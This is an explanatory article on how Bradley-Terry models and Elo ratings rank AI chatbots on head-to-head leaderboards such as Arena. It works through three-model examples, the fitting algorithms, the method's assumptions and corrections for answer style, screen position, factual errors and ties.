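# How Bradley-Terry models rank AI systems that faced different opponents

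## Why win rates mislead when opponents differ

Developers and buyers of AI models consult leaderboards, public tables that rank models by performance. On many leaderboards, every model answers the same fixed questions, so the scores can be compared directly. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, point out that this method falls short for chatbots because fixed questions can leak into training data and much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer.

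A head-to-head leaderboard ranks models by contests instead of an exam. In each contest, called a paired comparison, two models answer the same request, and a person or another model judges which answer is better. The result is a win, a loss or a tie. A model's win rate is the share of its contests it won, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

An AI model's win rate depends on its opponents as well as its own quality, so a ranking by win rate can put the weaker of two models on top. Win rates would rank models fairly if all of them met the same opponents equally often. This almost never happens on AI leaderboards, because models are added and removed over time and most possible pairings are rare or missing. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model a single strength score that accounts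 for the strength of its opponents.

### How Arena collects its votes

Arena is a public website where people compare AI models by voting. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. The company shortened the name to Arena in January 2026.

A visitor types any request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting until one model seems better, then votes. Chiang and colleagues describe two more buttons for visitors who cannot decide, "tie" and "both are bad". (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) drops the "both are bad" votes, while *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts them as ties.) The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It then draws new models for the next request, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI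 Models in Battle Mode*.

Visitors who knew the models' names before voting might vote for a brand. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. Visitors can also pick two named models and compare them, but those votes don't count. Since March 2026 Arena has also turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two randomly drawn models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these votes began to count on 12 May.

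On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, up from 9,191,536 votes on 422 models four days earlier. Arena also runs leaderboards for images, video, web development and other uses. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, put the total across the platform at more than 82 million votes in June 2026 (*$100M in eight months*).

Arena's nine million votes cover 427 models, which can form 90,951 different pairings, so an even spread would give each pairing only about 100 votes. The actual spread is far from even, because Arena draws new and leading models more often than others and withdraws old ones. A model withdrawn in 2024 has never faced one added in 2026, and never will unless Arena brings it back. New models also start with little data. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a public model needs at least 1,000 votes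 before it gets a place on the leaderboard, which would be two or three votes per opponent if spread evenly across the other 426 models.

Coverage means which pairings have taken place and how often. Full coverage requires a round robin, in which every model meets every other, and a round robin is balanced if all pairs meet equally often. Sports leagues can manage this because their teams stay the same for a season, but Arena adds models too quickly. Giving five new models 100 votes against each of 422 existing ones, and against each other, would take 212,000 votes, while the text leaderboard gained about 50,000 in the four days in which it grew by five models.

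Coverage can be represented as a network called the comparison graph. Each model is a point, and a link joins any two models that have met, weighted by the number of votes comparing them. Two models without a direct link can still have a path between them through shared opponents, and a ranking method can compare them only through such paths.

### A worked example

Take three models, A, B and C, with the following record.

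| Pairing | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | A wins 40, B wins 20 |
| B against C | 240 | B wins 192, C wins 48 |
| A against C | 0 | none |

B has won 212 of its 300 contests, a win rate of 70.7%. A has won 40 of 60, or 66.7%. C has won 48 of 240, or 20%. By win rate B comes first. Yet A and B have met 60 times, and A won two times in three. (For now, take these shares as exact and ignore the luck in 60 votes.)

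B's win rate is misleading because it depends on B's opponent mix, meaning which opponents it met and how often. A win rate is the average of a model's results against each opponent, weighted by the share of its contests played against that opponent. B won 33.3% of its contests against A and 80% against C. It played a fifth of its contests against A and four fifths against C, so its win rate is 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.8 × 80% = 70.7%.

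If B had instead met A 240 times and C 60 times, with the same chance of beating each, it would have won 128 of 300 contests, or 42.7%. Depending on the schedule, B's win rate could be anywhere from 33.3% to 80% with no change in B. A's 66.7% also depends on its schedule, which was hard because A faced only B.

A balanced round robin would settle the order. B's win rate would be the average of 33.3% against A and 80% against C, which is 56.7%. A already has 66.7% against B, so it would finish ahead if it won more than about 47% of its contests with C. That seems very likely, since C lost 80% of its contests with B, but it is uncertain because A and C have never met.

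Real schedules produce the same distortion. In the early Arena, Chiang and colleagues collected more votes on pairs of models that performed similarly, since those are the hardest to tell apart. This pulls win rates towards 50%, because a strong model that mostly faces other strong models wins about half the time, and so does a weak model that mostly faces weak ones.

*Age of LLM* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models play a two-player strategy game against each other. Its public leaderboard ranks models by points per match, which the paper warns is "not directly comparable across models that faced different opponent mixes". The paper also fits a Bradley-Terry model to produce a ranking that adjusts for opponents. GPT-5.5 topped the leaderboard with seven wins in seven matches. With so few matches, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 100%, and that range accounts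 only for chance, not for which opponents it faced.

Missing opponents can also cast doubt on a published ranking. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the platform, reported that the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was rated 49 points above the June version, which implies winning about 57% of direct contests. Possible causes included the March version's departure from Arena before many newer models joined, a change in the platform's users, and a real preference for the older model. Because LMSYS could still run the March version, it could test the first explanation by returning the model to Arena. After 1,000 new votes, the model's results against other models held up, which counts against missing opponents as the cause in this case.

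### One strength per model

To resolve the example, we need to assume something about how results carry over from one opponent to another. The additive-strength assumption is that each model has a single strength, and the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

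The Bradley-Terry model puts this into a formula. Write uA for the strength of A and uB for the strength of B. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

When A and B are equally strong, the formula gives A a one-half probability of winning. As A's strength increases relative to B's, this probability approaches one but never reaches it. A's odds are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, and the natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, equals uA − uB.

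In the example, A beat B at odds of 40 to 20, or 2 to 1, so A's strength exceeds B's by ln 2 = 0.69. B beat C at odds of 4 to 1, so B's strength exceeds C's by ln 4 = 1.39. The two gaps add up to 2.08, or ln 8, so A should beat C at odds of 8 to 1, or in 88.9% of contests, even though the data has no contests between them. The order is now A, B, C.

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates AI agents that play games against one another, writes the Bradley-Terry model in a form that some readers will find easier. Each AI model gets a positive number, and its chance of beating another is its own number divided by the sum of the two. The numbers for the three AI models here could be 8, 4 and 1, so that A beats B with probability 8/12, B beats C with probability 4/5, and A beats C with probability 8/9.

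These strengths reproduce the record perfectly only because A and C never met. If they had met and A had won 70% of the time, no three strengths could match all three results, so the fit would be approximate. Software usually picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable, which is called the maximum likelihood fit. The 88.9% prediction also depends on the assumption that a single strength describes each system against every opponent. C might have a skill that helps it against A but not against B, and this would go undetected without contests between A and C.

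### Reading Elo points

Leaderboards usually report ratings in Elo points, a scale from competitive chess, rather than in log-odds. Arena at first also used the chess method to calculate ratings, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. In December 2023 it switched to Bradley-Terry but kept the Elo scale. LMSYS reasoned that the order of the games should not matter, because the platform had the full history of contests and most of its models did not change over time.

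On the Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A gap in log-odds multiplied by 400/ln 10, about 174, gives the gap in Elo points. The win probability for a given gap in points is 1/(1 + 10^(−gap/400)). If the data contain ties, this figure is an expected score that counts a tie as half a win, not strictly a chance of winning.

| Gap in log-odds | Odds | Chance of winning | Elo points |
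|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% | 10 |
| 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 0.69 (A over B) | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 120 |
| 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 1.39 (B over C) | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 241 |
| 2.08 (A over C) | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 361 |
| 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 400 |

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Leaderboards therefore use different reference points. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* sets its weakest model to 0, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* sets the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 1,000, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives a model with a strength of zero a score of 1,500. A score of 1,200 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 1,200 on another.

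The top models on a leaderboard can be almost evenly matched. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 1,520. With a seven-point lead, Carbon would be expected to win 51% of direct contests between them. It would be expected to win about 55% against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which was fifteenth with 1,493 points, and about 78% against IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, which was further down with 1,305.

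### Four views and three questions

Researchers and leaderboard operators disagree about whether the basic Bradley-Terry model is enough. Some think one fitted strength per AI system is sufficient and value the simplicity. Others keep the single strength but correct for things that sway votes without making an answer better, such as its length or its place on the screen. A third group would give every pairing equal weight in the fit, so that the pairings a platform samples most do not dominate the scores. The most sceptical think no single scale describes the systems, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

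These camps disagree about how much precision is lost when some pairings are missing, whether the choice of models and pairings biases the scores, and how firmly the votes establish a leaderboard's ranks.

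## The case for fitting one strength per model

Fitting one strength per competitor and ranking by it is the oldest answer to unequal schedules, and also the simplest.

### From chess players to chatbots

The method began with chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, looked for a fair way to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. He represented each player's strength with a positive number, used the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, and searched for the numbers that made the actual results most probable.

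In *Introductory note to 1928*, the statistician Mark Glickman says he knows of no publication of this formula for chess before Zermelo's. Zermelo tried it on the 1924 New York masters' tournament, won by the former world champion Emanuel Lasker. Lasker, also a mathematician, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to express appreciation. Researchers then mostly ignored Zermelo's paper for about 25 years. Bradley and Terry reached the same formula in 1952, using nearly the same method of calculation, without citing Zermelo. In a passage reprinted in *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?*, they advised readers to judge differences using the logarithms of the strengths. Leaderboards still do this, since Elo points are rescaled logarithms.

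Zermelo gave no argument for choosing this formula over others. Two years earlier, the psychologist Louis Thurstone had argued for a similar one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days does not always prefer the same one. He reasoned that each sample makes an impression that varies from moment to moment around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at the time. Suppose the impressions follow a bell curve, vary independently, and vary equally widely for every sample. Then the chance of preferring one sample depends only on the gap between the two typical values, which is the additive-strength assumption.

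Thurstone's bell curve and Zermelo's formula give slightly different chances of winning for the same gap in strength. In the example with models A, B and C, A would beat C in 89.8% of contests under Thurstone's version and 88.9% under Zermelo's. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, note that the two usually produce very similar fits. Arena's statisticians chose Zermelo's version. In their 2024 paper on the platform, Chiang and the other LMSYS researchers treat Bradley-Terry strengths as the standard score for head-to-head votes.

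### Finding the strengths that fit best

The likelihood is the probability of the recorded results under a given set of strengths. Write a, b and c for the positive strengths of A, B and C. A beat B 40 times and lost 20, and B beat C 192 times and lost 48, so the likelihood is

L = (a/(a+b))^40 × (b/(a+b))^20 × (b/(b+c))^192 × (c/(b+c))^48

(The full formula also has a factor, independent of the strengths, for the number of orders in which the results could have come.) The maximum likelihood fit is the set of strengths that makes L largest, in this case 8, 4 and 1. Setting A equal to B while keeping B four times as strong as C would make the record about 30 times less probable.

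With many AI models nobody can guess the best values, but calculus gives a condition that they must meet. It is easiest to work with the logarithm of L and with strengths on the log-odds scale. Let p(i,j) be the predicted chance that model i beats model j. If model i's strength goes up by a tiny amount, each of its wins over j raises log L by 1 − p(i,j) times that amount, and each loss to j lowers log L by p(i,j) times that amount. Adding these up over all of i's contests gives

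slope for model i = (wins of i) − (sum over opponents j of n(i,j) × p(i,j))

where n(i,j) is the number of contests between i and j. At the top of the hill the slope is zero for every model, so

wins of i = sum over opponents j of n(i,j) × p(i,j)

The right-hand side is model i's expected number of wins, given the strengths, the opponents it met and how often it met each. At the best fit, every model's actual wins equal its expected wins. The fitted strengths in the example satisfy this condition. A should win two thirds of its 60 contests with B, which is 40. B should win a third of those 60 and four fifths of its 240 contests with C, which is 20 + 192 = 212. C should win a fifth of those 240, which is 48.

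When strengths are on the log-odds scale, the likelihood has a single peak, so a fitting method that keeps increasing the likelihood will not get stuck at a lower peak. The peak is at finite strengths only if no group of models has won, or lost, every contest against the rest.

The fit still needs a reference point, since doubling every strength changes no prediction. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100. Chiang and colleagues set the first model's log-odds strength to zero. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so each strength is the model's odds of beating an average opponent. On Newman's scale, A, B and C have strengths of about 2.52, 1.26 and 0.31.

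### Where the adjustment for opponents comes from

The Bradley-Terry fit adjusts for opponent mix entirely by requiring each model's actual wins to equal its expected wins. Dividing both by the number of contests shows that a model's win rate must equal its average predicted chance of winning, weighted by how often it met each opponent. A model that faced strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one with the same win rate against weak opponents.

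Suppose a fourth model, D, has the same record as B, 212 wins in 300 contests, or 70.7%. If D had faced only A, the fit would place D 153 Elo points above A. If D had faced only C, the fit would place it 208 points below A. B, which faced both, sits 120 points below A.

A change in schedule can change a model's win rate without changing its fitted strength. Under the alternative schedule described earlier, B's win rate drops to 42.7%, but its expected wins also drop, from 212 to 128, so its fitted strength stays the same.

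Hamilton and colleagues describe another way to see the adjustment, which one of them, Firth, proposed in 2022. It uses two ratings. The first is a competitor's average chance of beating each of the others, as in a balanced round robin. The second is its actual wins divided by a number of "effective matches", which is lower than the number it played if its schedule was hard and higher if its schedule was easy. Requiring the two ratings to agree for every competitor again gives the condition that actual wins equal expected wins.

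| Model | Wins | Contests played | Win rate | Effective matches | Wins per effective match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 66.7% | 51 | 77.8% |
| B | 212 | 300 | 70.7% | 374 | 56.7% |
| C | 48 | 240 | 20.0% | 309 | 15.6% |

B's 300 contests count as 374 because four fifths of them were against C, while A's 60 count as only 51 because A never played C.

For a fixed schedule, the fit depends only on each model's total number of wins. Beating the strongest opponent earns no more credit than beating the weakest, as long as the model played both. This is because the schedule already determines how many wins to expect from a model of a given strength, and a win over any opponent adds one to the total.

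### Zermelo's update

The condition gives no direct formula for the strengths, because each expected number of wins depends on all the strengths at once. Zermelo's solution was to start with a guess and improve it in rounds. Since p(i,j) is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths, the condition can be rearranged into

new strength of i = (wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n(i,j) / (strength of i + strength of j))

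Each model starts with a strength of 1. Because all opponents are equally strong in the first round, the new strengths are just twice the win rates. A gets 40 / (60/2) = 1.33, B gets 212 / (60/2 + 240/2) = 1.41, and C gets 48 / (240/2) = 0.40. B is still ahead, as it was by win rate.

The second round uses these new values. A's only opponent, B, now has a strength of 1.41, while B's most frequent opponent has a strength of 0.40. A therefore rises to 40 / (60/2.75) = 1.83, and B falls to 212 / (60/2.75 + 240/1.81) = 1.37. A now leads, and the gap widens each round until it settles.

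| Round | A | B | C | A's lead over B in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 0.40 | −10 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.37 | 0.36 | 50 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.35 | 0.35 | 80 |
| 5 | 2.44 | 1.33 | 0.34 | 106 |
| 11 | 2.62 | 1.32 | 0.33 | 120 |

In the limit the strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 0.5, which is the same as 8 : 4 : 1.

Zermelo's update is reliable but can be slow. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, showed that it belongs to a large family of methods. In each round, these methods replace the likelihood with a simpler curve that touches it at the current guess and lies below it everywhere else, then move to the top of that curve, which never worsens the fit. Hunter used the same method to build updates for versions of the formula with ties, home advantage or more than two competitors.

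The main alternative, the Newton-Raphson method, needs fewer rounds, but each one requires inverting a large matrix. Hunter compared the two on the 2002 NASCAR season, which had 83 drivers, using a version of the formula for races with many entrants. The simple update took 26 rounds and 0.22 million arithmetic operations, while a modified Newton-Raphson method took 10 rounds and 14.45 million.

For plain two-way contests, Hunter's recipe gives back Zermelo's own update and so is no faster. Newman found a faster one by grouping the terms of the same condition differently:

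new strength of i = (sum over j of (i's wins over j) × (strength of j) / (strength of i + strength of j)) / (sum over j of (j's wins over i) / (strength of i + strength of j))

Newman proved that this update reaches the same strengths, and in some tests it did so over a hundred times faster. In the three-model example, updating A, B and C in turn gives exactly 8 : 4 : 1 in the second round. This example favors the update because A and C each have only one opponent.

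### Elo as a running approximation

Most people know this family of methods through Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. According to Glickman, the United States adopted Elo's system in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s. Chess players improve and decline, and officials had to update ratings by hand, so Elo needed a rule that used only the latest results:

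new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning that the old ratings imply. K sets how many points one game can move a rating.

Elo updates ratings using the difference between the result and the expected result, which also appears in the slope of the likelihood for a single game. Each update is therefore a small step that increases the likelihood of the latest game's result. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that the match is exact only when the expected result follows the logistic curve implied by Zermelo's formula. Elo's own book used Thurstone's bell curve, for which the match is approximate.

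An Elo rating depends on the order of the games because each update starts from the previous ratings. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 points, with K set to 32, and play each other twice, winning once each. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. A is then the favourite, so it loses 17.5 points when B wins the second game, and B finishes three points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes three points ahead. A Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal strengths in either order.

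Over a longer run the effect can be large. Suppose A won 40 games against B and then lost 20. With K at 32, Elo would end with B more than 200 points ahead, even though A won two-thirds of the games. Favoring recent results may be right for chess players, whose recent form matters more, but it is an error for two AI models that have not changed between games.

A running rating also keeps fluctuating around the true value, because each result can move it by up to K points even after thousands of games. In a post on extending both methods, Arena describes the fact that the running score "never converges" as both a benefit and a drawback, since the score can also follow changes in strength. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes the rating slower to reach the right value. Szczecinski applied this analysis to six years of the FIFA men's ranking and found that it had not converged for the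 vast majority of national teams.

*Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* (Wise, 2021) shows that applying Elo's formula to a large batch of games at once causes a different problem. Suppose a program rated 1,250 wins 65% of its games against an equal-rated opponent, which corresponds to a true rating of about 1,358. With K at 116, the formula gives it 1,320 after a batch of four games and 8,210 after a batch of 400. The formula calculates expected wins from the old rating throughout, so the surplus of actual over expected wins keeps growing with the number of games. Wise's corrected version calculates expected wins from the new rating and gives 1,356 for the batch of 400.

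### Why Arena changed its method

While Arena still used Elo's running rule, a large K let new AI models climb quickly but made everyone's ratings jump around, and a small K kept ratings steadier but slowed new models' climb. To fix this, LMSYS shuffled the record of games into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each, and combined the results. The combined ratings were stable, but the confidence intervals from the same runs were too wide because they still reflected the noise of the running rule.

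When LMSYS switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, it had about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. The new ratings were very close to the averages of the shuffled Elo runs, and the ranking hardly changed. This is to be expected, since shuffling removes most of the effect of vote order. The switch improved the confidence intervals, which now varied sensibly with the number of votes on each model.

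Elo has mostly lost its practical advantage of being faster to compute. Ustalov (2024), in *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica*, timed both methods on 1.7 million Arena comparisons of 129 models. On a desktop computer, the Bradley-Terry fit took 1.2 seconds and Elo took 1.3. The Bradley-Terry code that Arena used at the time took 52 seconds. LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, a package it describes as more than 30 times faster than its old code. Arena named this package as its ranking code in its April 2026 policy, so anyone can rerun the method on the share of votes that the company publishes.

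### The arguments for a single strength

The strongest practical argument is that the fit uses indirect evidence, so it can compare A and C through their contests with B. Hamilton and colleagues recount an argument by Jech (1983) for how to use this evidence. Suppose A plays B once and B plays C once. If A beats B and B beats C, that counts as a win for A over C. If C beats B and B beats A, it counts as a win for C over A. Any other result is ignored. In the example, the first outcome has probability 2/3 × 4/5 = 8/15 and the second 1/3 × 1/5 = 1/15, so A's odds against C are 8 to 1, the same as the Bradley-Terry formula gives.

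Jech called this the only correct way to compare teams in an incomplete tournament, which Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". The argument relies on the assumption that a win over B means the same thing for A as for C, but no method can compare A and C without some assumption of this kind. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that methods that count wins pair by pair don't use paths through shared opponents.

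Another argument for the Bradley-Terry formula is that it needs fewer numbers. A full table of win rates for n models needs n(n−1)/2 numbers, one for each pairing, while the formula needs n−1, since one strength is fixed. For Arena's 427 models, this means 426 numbers instead of 90,951, so there are about 21,700 votes for each strength, compared with about 100 for each pairing. Fang and colleagues also note that, with so few numbers, the formula cannot represent every pattern of results.

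Supporters also point out that many different starting points lead to the same formula. Hamilton and colleagues collected more than a dozen. One is the principle that, once the schedule is fixed, a ranking should need only the win totals. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reversing all three results still leaves every model with one win, so the principle requires both sets of results to be equally probable. In the example, the first set has probability 2/3 × 4/5 × 1/9 and the reversed set has probability 1/3 × 1/5 × 8/9, both equal to 8/135. Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that only the Bradley-Terry formula has this property.

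Another route to the formula comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that a person's relative preference between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. A third uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Of all the tables of win probabilities that would reproduce every model's total wins, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, which means roughly that it adds the least to what those totals already show. Thurstone's account of fluctuating impressions also leads to the formula after a small change. If an impression reflects the strongest of many small stimuli instead of their average, another distribution replaces the bell curve and the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

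These derivations don't show that people actually vote this way. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that some of them nearly restate one another, and Luce doubted that entropy was a suitable principle for human choices. But the derivations do make clear what someone assumes by using the formula, and they give a reason to prefer it to other single-strength formulas that fit about as well.

There is some evidence that simple methods also predict well when their assumptions fail. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested rating systems on match records from a range of games. Most of the records clearly departed from the Bradley-Terry formula, yet Elo often predicted results better than more complex systems built to handle such departures.

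### What the fit assumes

Additivity is the most demanding assumption because it constrains win rates as well as the order of the models. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the example, A must therefore beat C in at least 80% of contests. No set of strengths can reproduce circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors, because they break this rule.

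The formula also treats voters as alike, or at least as drawn from one group whose opinions vary in the same way. In 1927, Thurstone thought it safe to pool many judges as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular features. A split group can break additivity even if it holds within each half. Suppose half the voters prefer A to B at odds of 9 to 1 and B to C at the same odds, while the other half see no difference among the three. Over all voters, A beats B 70% of the time, and B beats C 70% of the time. From those two rates, the formula would predict that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

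A model's strength has to stay constant over the period of the fit. This is why, when LMSYS changed methods, it separated the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, whose votes it had previously combined. Arena has done much the same since. A sample ranking published with LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as separate entrants, with scores of 1,124, 1,098 and 1,075. Splitting versions leaves each one with only part of the votes. It also cannot catch every change, because companies can alter a model they host without telling anyone.

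The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all the votes, which is correct only if the votes are independent. A visitor who votes fifty times with the same taste provides less information than fifty visitors who vote once each. The estimated strengths may still be about right if such visitors resemble everyone else, but the estimates will appear more precise than they are.

Finally, the choice of pairings must not depend on results missing from the record. Choosing them by recorded results is less of a problem. The early Arena favoured pairs of models with similar scores, based on votes it had kept. The chance of drawing a pair then depended on those votes and not directly on the unknown strengths, so it drops out of the likelihood. It would not drop out if, for example, a company tested several models, saw the votes, and let only the best one's results count. Fang and colleagues state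 the usual condition more strictly, saying that the choice of whom to compare should not depend on the competitors' strengths at all.

Chiang and colleagues, Arena's statisticians, did not claim that these assumptions hold exactly. They point out that even if the formula is wrong, the fit settles on one set of strengths as votes accumulate, and a standard correction keeps the confidence intervals valid. Those strengths are the ones whose predictions come closest, on average, to the votes. But the average depends on how often each pair of models meets, so when additivity fails, a different schedule can produce different strengths and even a different order, however many votes the platform collects.

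## The case for correcting for style, position, ties and judges

In the basic Bradley-Terry model, each vote depends only on the two systems' strengths and chance. Analysts who want to correct for other influences, such as an answer's length or its place on the screen, add a term to the formula for each one.

### Adding terms to the formula

Statisticians call a measured feature of a comparison a covariate. Write xA for a covariate's value in A's answer, xB for its value in B's, and v for its effect on votes. Then

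log-odds of A beating B = uA − uB + (xA − xB)·v

With several covariates, each difference gets its own coefficient and the formula adds up the products.

Suppose x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and v is 0.41. If two models are equally strong and only one writes a long answer, the long answer has odds of 1.5 to 1 and wins 60% of the time. If both answers are long, or both short, the length term is zero and only the models' strengths affect the odds.

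The same v applies to every model, so a covariate adds one number to the fit however many models there are. The software chooses v and the strengths together by maximum likelihood. Each model's actual wins still equal its expected wins, and the covariate adds another condition:

sum over all votes of (xA − xB) × (result − predicted chance of A winning) = 0

In the example, the fit must predict that long answers beat short ones exactly as often as they actually do. If long answers win more often than the strengths alone would explain, v rises until the predictions match, and the estimated strengths of models that usually write long answers fall.

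### Style control

Arena's first covariates appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

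Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If length is measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other gains about 43 Elo points, which raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

These coefficients depend on which other covariates are in the fit. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain lists. The choice of covariates also changed the ranks, as in this selection from LMSYS's overall ranking:

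| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

ChatGPT-4o stayed first, but Grok-2 mini fell twelve places. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length had the larger coefficient.

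Arena later extended the method to emojis and tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers did so 54% of the time. Arena thinks the second result reflects users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. If so, the effect of tone depends on the request, and a single coefficient gives only the average effect.

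### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, style control was applied to a model that Meta had tuned to please voters. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement, also quoted there, had advertised a score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick.

The Decoder reported that the model fell from second place to fifth with style control on. LMArena then ranked the version that Meta had released to the public. Tech Edition reported in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* that this version finished below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been available for some time.

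Length and formatting therefore explain only part of the customised version's success. Emojis and tone may explain some of the rest, since Arena found that the customised version also dropped when the fit included them. The two versions may also have differed in ways unrelated to style. Because a covariate can only remove an influence that someone has thought to measure, LMArena dealt with the wider problem by changing its rules for entrants.

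### Search, position and developer

In August 2025, Arena decided to rank models on its search leaderboard by the standard Bradley-Terry fit, without controlling for style. It had noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, and wanted to study the difference first. The announcement implies that style-controlled scores were already the default on other leaderboards.

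Arena added two more covariates in May 2026, when it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. In these contests, the site shows a visitor two new answers partway through a chat with one model. Arena found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns. Each bias now has its own term in the fit for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

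If the site assigns sides at random, the left-hand advantage helps every model about equally over many votes. The developer advantage does not even out, because a company with popular chatbots supplies the earlier turns more often, so its other models would benefit more often. If the advantage is worth 35 Elo points and one company's models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of these chats, its models would gain about 14 points on average, twice the gap between first and second place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

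### Factual errors

People often vote without checking whether an answer is true. In July 2026 Arena introduced a correction for this that uses a second, factual contest instead of a covariate. Arena samples contests at random, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual contest, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win.

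An answer with no checkable claims ties if its rival's claims are true on the whole and wins if they are false. Arena leaves out contests in which neither answer makes a checkable claim. For the text leaderboard, it checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 contests and found 87% of them true.

Arena then looks for one set of strengths that fits both kinds of result, by minimising

0.75 × (misfit to human votes) + 0.25 × (misfit to factual results) + a small penalty on large strengths

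Suppose A wins 64% of human votes against B, a lead of 100 Elo points, but earns 40% of the credit in the factual contests. With just these two models, the combined fit gives A a 58% chance of beating B (0.75 × 64% + 0.25 × 40%), which cuts its lead to 56 points.

Arena chose the 25% weight on factuality itself, whereas a style coefficient is estimated from the votes. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* argues that this weight is heavy enough to keep unreliable models from scoring high, but notes that the fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what is most useful to people. Visitors have to switch on the factual ranking. As the factual weight rises, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models tend to gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's and Google's tend to fall or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply.

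### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula allows only a win or a loss, so ties need separate treatment. The usual method counts a tie as half a win for each side, which shrinks the gaps between models. In the running example, A beat B 40 times and lost 20 times, a lead of 120 Elo points. If they had also tied 30 times, A would have 55 wins out of 90 and a lead of 79 points.

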